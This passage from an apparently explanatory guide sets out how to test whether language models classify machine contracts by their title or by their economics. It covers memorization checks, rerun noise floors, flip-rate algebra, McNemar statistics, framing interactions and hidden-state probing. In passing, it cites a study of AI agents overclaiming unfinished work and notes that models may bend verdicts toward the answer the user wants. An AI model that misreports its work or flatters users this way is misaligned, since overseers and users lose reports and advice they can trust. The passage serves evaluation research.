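To catch a model that has only memorized the one-dollar lease from textbooks, testers can add a companion item with the same correct verdict, in which buying the machine costs $2,500 and returning it costs $4,000. If a model gets the first item right and the second wrong, testers should ask it which choice is cheaper, because the error may come from comparing the costs incorrectly rather than from lacking a memorized answer.

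Famous cases are harder to disguise because a model could recognize *Gregory* from the sequence of steps even if the names and dates were changed. To check for this, testers could write a counterpart in which the new company receives a working business and runs it for ten years. A model that still rules against the taxpayer, and gives the reasons from *Gregory*, is probably reciting the case.

Some words reveal the answer. If a contract offers the machine "for the nominal price of $1", the word "nominal" already states the result of the legal test, and if the facts call a deal a "sham", no analysis is needed. Testers can search for such words, but other clues are harder to spot. Giannouris and colleagues found that their favorable and unfavorable facts were similar in length, but 27% of the unfavorable ones contained numbers, against 17% of the favorable ones. In the machine item, "$1" appears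 only when the answer is "security interest". Testers could add an unrelated $1 charge to both versions, say for a registration sticker, to check whether a model is reacting to the figure rather than to the purchase option.

A model may treat an odd contract as a drafting error and answer the question the user presumably meant to ask. This could happen if a "Secured Loan" ends with the return of the machine, or if a customer pays full price for half the machine's life. The reviewing lawyers can rate how realistic each version seems, and testers can check whether errors are concentrated in the least realistic ones. Testers can also repeat the test with edited real contracts, which give them less control but have more natural text.

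Finally, a short, tidy contract followed by a two-way question looks like an exam. A model may apply textbook law more carefully to an exam than to a busy user's request, so a good result might not carry over to ordinary work. Testers can place the contract among routine documents and ask a practical question, such as whether the manufacturer must file a public notice to protect its claim against the customer's other creditors. The answer is yes in the one-dollar rows and generally no in the others. Testers should ask what the law requires, because a cautious adviser might recommend filing in every case. If the model follows the title more often in the practical version than in the exam version, testers should use the practical version to predict how it will treat real contracts.

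## How to score the test

Models sometimes give different verdicts on exactly the same prompt, so testers first need to measure the noise floor, which is how often a verdict changes when they run the same prompt again. Without it, sending each version of a contract to a model once and counting how often the verdict changes with the title would overstate the title's effect.

### The same question asked twenty times

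The main legal measurement is in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025), which used 500 US federal appeals decisions in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 reduced each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names because models had almost certainly seen the originals in training. Three models then answered each question 20 times, with identical text and the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero.

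Blair-Stanek and Van Durme called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all favor the same party.

| Model | Unstable questions | Implied noise floor | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 1–6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 4–23% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 5–27% | 46.4% |

The share of unstable questions overstates the noise floor, because two runs of an unstable question often agree. If 19 answers favor one party and one favors the other, the question counts as unstable, but two of those runs picked at random would disagree only 10% of the time. With a 10–10 split, they would disagree about 53% of the time. The "implied noise floor" column applies these two extremes to each model's unstable questions.

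A legal expert compared some of the contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed because the models gave the arguments different weight from one run to the next. Stability didn't guarantee accuracy, since Claude was by far the most stable model but agreed with the courts only slightly more often than chance.

The models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on 24 of the 500, compared with about 12 expected if their instability were unrelated. Testers therefore can't use one model's noise floor for another. The limited overlap also weakens the argument that models are unstable only where the law is evenly balanced, because a balanced question should make all of them unstable. But every question in the study had divided a court, so the results don't show how stable the models would be on easy ones.

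These models date from 2024, and newer measurements mostly come from tasks outside law. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether an AI agent had admitted to leaving work unfinished, in 774 cases with eight verdicts each. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each at temperature zero. Its verdicts flipped 6.4% of the time overall, but 32.2% of the time on the ten prompts where any flipped. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) tested two models chosen because they were closely matched, and found that 21.2% of outcomes changed on a rerun.

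Close calls seem to flip most. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests this is because small differences in how the hardware carries out a calculation matter a lot when a model gives a possible next word a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, but barely matter when the probability is near 0 or 1. The noise floor may therefore be far lower for the one-dollar lease than for a split appeal.

In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model listed the legal issues in court judgments twice at temperature zero. The two lists scored 78.3% for overlap, compared with 88.1% for lists by two human experts. However, listing issues leaves more room for variation than choosing between "lease" and "security interest".

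A bank testing its contract-screening tool should use the same temperature the tool runs at in practice, because temperature affects how consistently a model answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature one.

### What a raw flip rate hides

Suppose a model answers "lease" with probability $p$ when a contract is titled "Lease" and with probability $q$ when the same contract is titled "Secured Loan". If testers run each version once, the chance that the two verdicts differ is

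$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)=\underbrace{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}_{\text{noise floor}}+(p-q)^2$$

The noise floor is the average of the rates at which each version's answer changes on a rerun, $2p(1-p)$ and $2q(1-q)$. Only the disagreement between versions above that floor, $(p-q)^2$, comes from the title.

If $p$ is 0.6 and $q$ is 0.5, the verdicts differ 50% of the time, but 49 of those 50 percentage points are noise. Reporting that the title change flips half the verdicts would therefore greatly overstate the label effect. Subtracting the noise leaves one point, which understates the effect, because the title raises the share of "lease" verdicts by ten points.

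Earlier results without a repeat run are hard to interpret because verdicts can change even when the question stays the same. When Sadhu and colleagues reworded a question, 14% to 23% of their small models' verdicts changed, which is within the range that reruns alone could produce in GPT-4o.

A model's agreement across rewordings should be compared with its agreement with itself on identical prompts. *JudgeSense* (2026) makes this comparison for 25 judge models on four non-legal tasks. Rewording reduced agreement on all four, by 0.181 on the most affected task and 0.057 on the next. Wording can therefore affect judgments beyond random variation, but the size of the effect depends on the task.

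Testers need at least two runs of every version to separate the two terms. With few runs, chance differences between the observed shares inflate the estimate of $(p-q)^2$. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) provides a correction for this. Testers can instead use the majority verdict across runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it took 11 runs on average for the majority to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability.

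Voting removes noise but not bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that repeating a model's essay scores only made a biased estimate more precise. Likewise, if the title of a one-dollar contract makes "lease" the model's more likely answer, adding votes will make the majority more likely to reach that wrong verdict.

### Invariance, sensitivity and the label effect

Write $f(x)$ for the model's verdict on the original contract and $f(x')$ for its verdict on the edited one. The correct verdicts are $y$ and $y'$. Invariance is a share of the should-not-change edits, and sensitivity is a share of the should-change edits:

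$$\text{Invariance}=\text{share with } f(x')=f(x)$$

$$\text{Sensitivity}=\text{share with } f(x)=y \text{ and } f(x')=y'$$

The label effect compares two titles on contracts with the same economics:

$$\text{Label effect}=P(\text{"lease"}\mid\text{title "Lease"})-P(\text{"lease"}\mid\text{title "Secured Loan"})$$

It has a sign. A positive value means that verdicts follow the title, and a negative value means that they move against it.

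In the main text of *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen and colleagues define change alignment as the share of should-change edits after which $f(x')\neq f(x)$. This formula counts any change, including one to a wrong verdict. A model that called every one-dollar contract a lease and every contract with a return clause a security interest would score 100%, despite being wrong every time. The sensitivity formula above corrects this by requiring the right verdict both before and after the edit.

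The flaw seems to be in the printed formula, not the published results. According to the paper's appendix, Chen and colleagues scored each answer against the list of articles that is correct after the edit, so an answer that changed to a wrong list would not have earned full marks.

That method has a different gap, because it doesn't check the model's answer before the edit. A model that cites the article on surrender in every case will be right about that article whenever an edit makes a defendant surrender. Change alignment also presumably gives partial credit, since the appendix treats exact matches as a separate measure. If so, a model could get most of the marks even if it ignored an edit that added one article to a list of three.

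### An invented example with 200 contracts

The numbers in this example are invented. Testers write 200 machine contracts with different goods and prices. Each has a one-dollar version and a return version, and each of those appears under both titles. The table shows how many times the model answers "lease".

| Economics | Title "Lease" | Title "Secured Loan" | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dollar option (correct: security interest) | 50 (25%) | 16 (8%) | +17 points |
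| Return (correct: lease) | 184 (92%) | 156 (78%) | +14 points |
| Effect of changing the option | +67 points | +70 points | |

A model that followed section 1-203 would shift its verdicts by 100 points when the purchase option changes and by 0 when the title changes. This model's verdicts shift by 68.5 and 15.5 points on average. The purchase option has more than four times the effect of the title, but that ratio alone makes the model look better than it is.

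The difference between the two averages is 53 points. Testers can get the same figure using only the two versions in which title and economics conflict. They subtract the share of "lease" verdicts on one-dollar contracts titled "Lease" (25%) from the share on return contracts titled "Secured Loan" (78%). A result of zero would mean title and economics had equal influence, and a negative result would mean the title had more.

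To test whether luck could explain the 17-point label effect, testers must look at each contract under both titles.

| One-dollar contracts | "Secured Loan" version called a lease | "Secured Loan" version called a security interest |
|---|---|---|
| "Lease" version called a lease | 10 | 40 |
| "Lease" version called a security interest | 6 | 144 |

McNemar's test uses only the 46 contracts whose verdict changed. Noise alone is equally likely to push a verdict in either direction, so without a label effect the 46 should split roughly 23 to 23. Here they split 40 to 6. With $b=40$ and $c=6$, the test statistic is

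$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{34^2}{46}\approx 25.1$$

Anything above 3.84 would be significant at the usual 5% level. The chance of a split at least this uneven without a label effect is about 3 in 10 million. For $n=200$ contracts, the approximate 95% interval for the label effect is

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}=0.17\pm 0.062$$

or about 11 to 23 points.

Suppose that rerunning either one-dollar version unchanged alters 12 of the 200 verdicts, a noise floor of 6%. Noise would then explain about 12 of the 46 changes, six in each direction, and the title would explain the other 34. Invariance is 77%, and a model this noisy could be expected to reach at most 94%.

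The formulas for should-change edits also give different results. Suppose the model sees 200 contracts titled "Lease" and gets both the one-dollar and the return version right for 138 of them and both wrong for four. Sensitivity is 138 out of 200, or 69%. The printed change-alignment formula also counts the four double errors, which gives 142 out of 200, or 71%. The gap is small because this model rarely gets both versions wrong, but it would be large for a model that often confused the two categories.

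These calculations treat the 200 contracts as independent. If testers made them by changing the numbers in ten basic contracts, the true uncertainty is larger, and they should calculate the interval by resampling whole families of contracts. Running each contract ten times still gives 200 cases, not 2,000. Testers who compare many titles or models will also find some effects by chance. To account for this, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) applies Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons, to its 18 McNemar tests.

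### How good scores can hide a label effect

A model can have high invariance overall and still fail on the contracts that matter most. Suppose 180 of 200 contracts contain an option to buy the machine for one dollar, which the model never misses. In the other 20, buying the machine costs $2,500 and returning it costs $4,000, and retitling the contract changes the model's verdict in 14 cases. Invariance is 93% over the whole set but only 30% on these 20 harder contracts, which are the kind someone would write to disguise a sale. Testers should therefore report invariance separately for each type of item.

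A model that calls nearly every contract a security interest also has high invariance. Such a model would do badly on a stricter measure, the share of contracts that a model gets right in all four versions. In the invented example, 84% of the individual verdicts are correct, but if the model gets all four versions right for 112 contracts, its stricter score is only 56%.

A label can change a model's answers without changing its accuracy. With the title "Lease", the model in the example is right on 334 of 400 contracts, or 83.5%. With "Secured Loan", it is right on 340, or 85%. The difference is small because the title "Lease" causes errors on the one-dollar contracts and prevents them on the return contracts. Testers should therefore compare how often the model answers "lease" under each title, rather than its accuracy.

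Opposite label effects can cancel in the same way. On 100 contracts in ordinary business language, a model might follow the title, with a label effect of +20 points. On another 100 that resemble textbook examples, the title "Lease" might make the model more likely to classify the contract as a disguised sale, with an effect of −20 points. The average effect is zero, so McNemar's test would not detect it. But the flip rate would still exceed the noise floor, because $(p-q)^2$ is positive whether the effect is positive or negative. The signed effect and the corrected flip rate are therefore both worth reporting.

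### Crossing the user's framing with the title

In practice, the manufacturer's lawyer usually sends a document called a "Lease", and the customer's lawyer argues that it is really a loan. If testers copied this pattern, they couldn't tell whether the model was following the title or the lawyer. They therefore need to pair every speaker with every title, using a new conversation for each pair. These invented figures show the share of one-dollar contracts that a model calls a lease.

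| Speaker | Title "Lease" | Title "Secured Loan" | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's lawyer | 12% | 5% | +7 points |
| Neutral | 25% | 8% | +17 points |
| Manufacturer's lawyer | 55% | 15% | +40 points |

An interaction means that the effect of the title depends on who is asking. Here the interaction is 40 minus 7, or 33 points. The framing effect gives the same result, because changing from the customer's lawyer to the manufacturer's adds 43 points under the title "Lease" and 10 under "Secured Loan", a difference of 33. The interaction would be zero if the label effect were the same in every row.

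The interaction in the table suggests that the model uses the title to justify the answer the user wants. Almost half of the wrong "lease" verdicts occur when the manufacturer's lawyer is asking and the title is "Lease", so a test with only neutral speakers would underestimate the problem. A negative interaction would mean that the title mattered less when the manufacturer's lawyer was asking, perhaps because the lawyer's obvious interest made the model read the terms more carefully.

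Effects can look smaller when percentages are near zero, which can create an apparent interaction. Testers can check for this by comparing odds, the number of "lease" verdicts for each "security interest" verdict. In this example, the interaction remains, because the title "Lease" multiplies the odds by about 2.6 for the customer's lawyer and 6.9 for the manufacturer's.

### Reading a judgment from inside the model

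All of these scores use the verdict, so they can't show whether a contract's title changed the model's judgment or only the answer it gave. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two using the models' hidden states. The "label" in the paper's title is an entry in a benchmark's answer key, such as "correct" or "incorrect", not the name parties give a contract.

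They had models judge whether an answer was correct, whether one statement followed from another, and whether a response was safe. They kept the material fixed and changed only the instruction. "Is the proposed answer correct?" might become "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", or the model might have to reply "No" to mean correct. Their method for the correctness tasks has three steps:

1. They record the hidden state just before the model answers the ordinary question. The average state for correct answers minus the average for incorrect ones gives a direction, and how far a new state lies along it is a score for "correct". They call this the readout.
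2. They compare the hidden states for the same material under different instructions. The differences concentrate in a few directions, typically about eight, which they call the expression subspace. Finding these directions requires no answer key.
3. They remove the part of the readout that lies in those directions. What remains is the isolated judgment.

The isolated judgment uses $(I-EE^\top)w$, where $w$ is the readout direction and the columns of $E$ are the directions of the expression subspace.

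They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank incorrect answers above correct ones.

Jang and colleagues tested four instruction changes that they had not used to find the subspace. On average, AUROC fell by 0.127 for the models' own verdicts and 0.129 for the plain readout, but only 0.024 for the isolated judgment. Removing the same number of random directions did not help, so the improvement depends on which directions they removed.

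Jang and colleagues also built the readout from the models' own verdicts on the ordinary questions, rather than from the answer key. They then looked at cases where a model contradicted itself once the question was negated. In those cases, the isolated judgment still matched the model's verdict on the ordinary question, with an AUROC of 0.953, which suggests that the model kept its judgment but expressed it wrongly.

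Testers could adapt this to the machine contract. They would find the expression subspace by varying how the model must answer, for instance by asking "Is this a lease?" and "Is this a security interest?" about the same document. Then they would change the contract's title. If the model answered "lease" while the isolated judgment still indicated a security interest, the model would probably have worked out the economics without using them in its answer. If the isolated judgment also changed, the title would seem to have affected the model's assessment.

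Testers would be mistaken to find the subspace by comparing contracts with different titles, because the title is part of what the model judges and those differences would include any effect it has on the judgment. Removing them would remove the label effect by construction, and the model's judgment would seem unaffected by titles. Testers also need to build the readout from contracts in which each title appears equally often with each set of economics, or the readout may simply detect the word "Lease".

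AUROC could also miss a label effect. Suppose a model answers "lease" when the lease score is above 5, and it gives one-dollar contracts a 2 and return contracts a 6. If the title "Lease" adds 4 to every score, the one-dollar contracts rise to 6 and the return contracts to 10. The model now wrongly calls every one-dollar contract a lease, but AUROC among contracts with that title is still 1 because the return contracts still rank higher. Testers should compare the scores of matched pairs directly.

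Even a clear result would not prove that the model bases its answer on the judgment that testers can read from its hidden state. Jang and colleagues shifted the verdict by pushing the hidden state along the readout direction, which is some evidence of a connection. But they claim only to have found a separation within the hidden state, not to explain how the model computes its answer. They studied two-way judgments with short answers, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. The method also requires access to hidden states, which the makers of the leading commercial models generally don't give outside testers.
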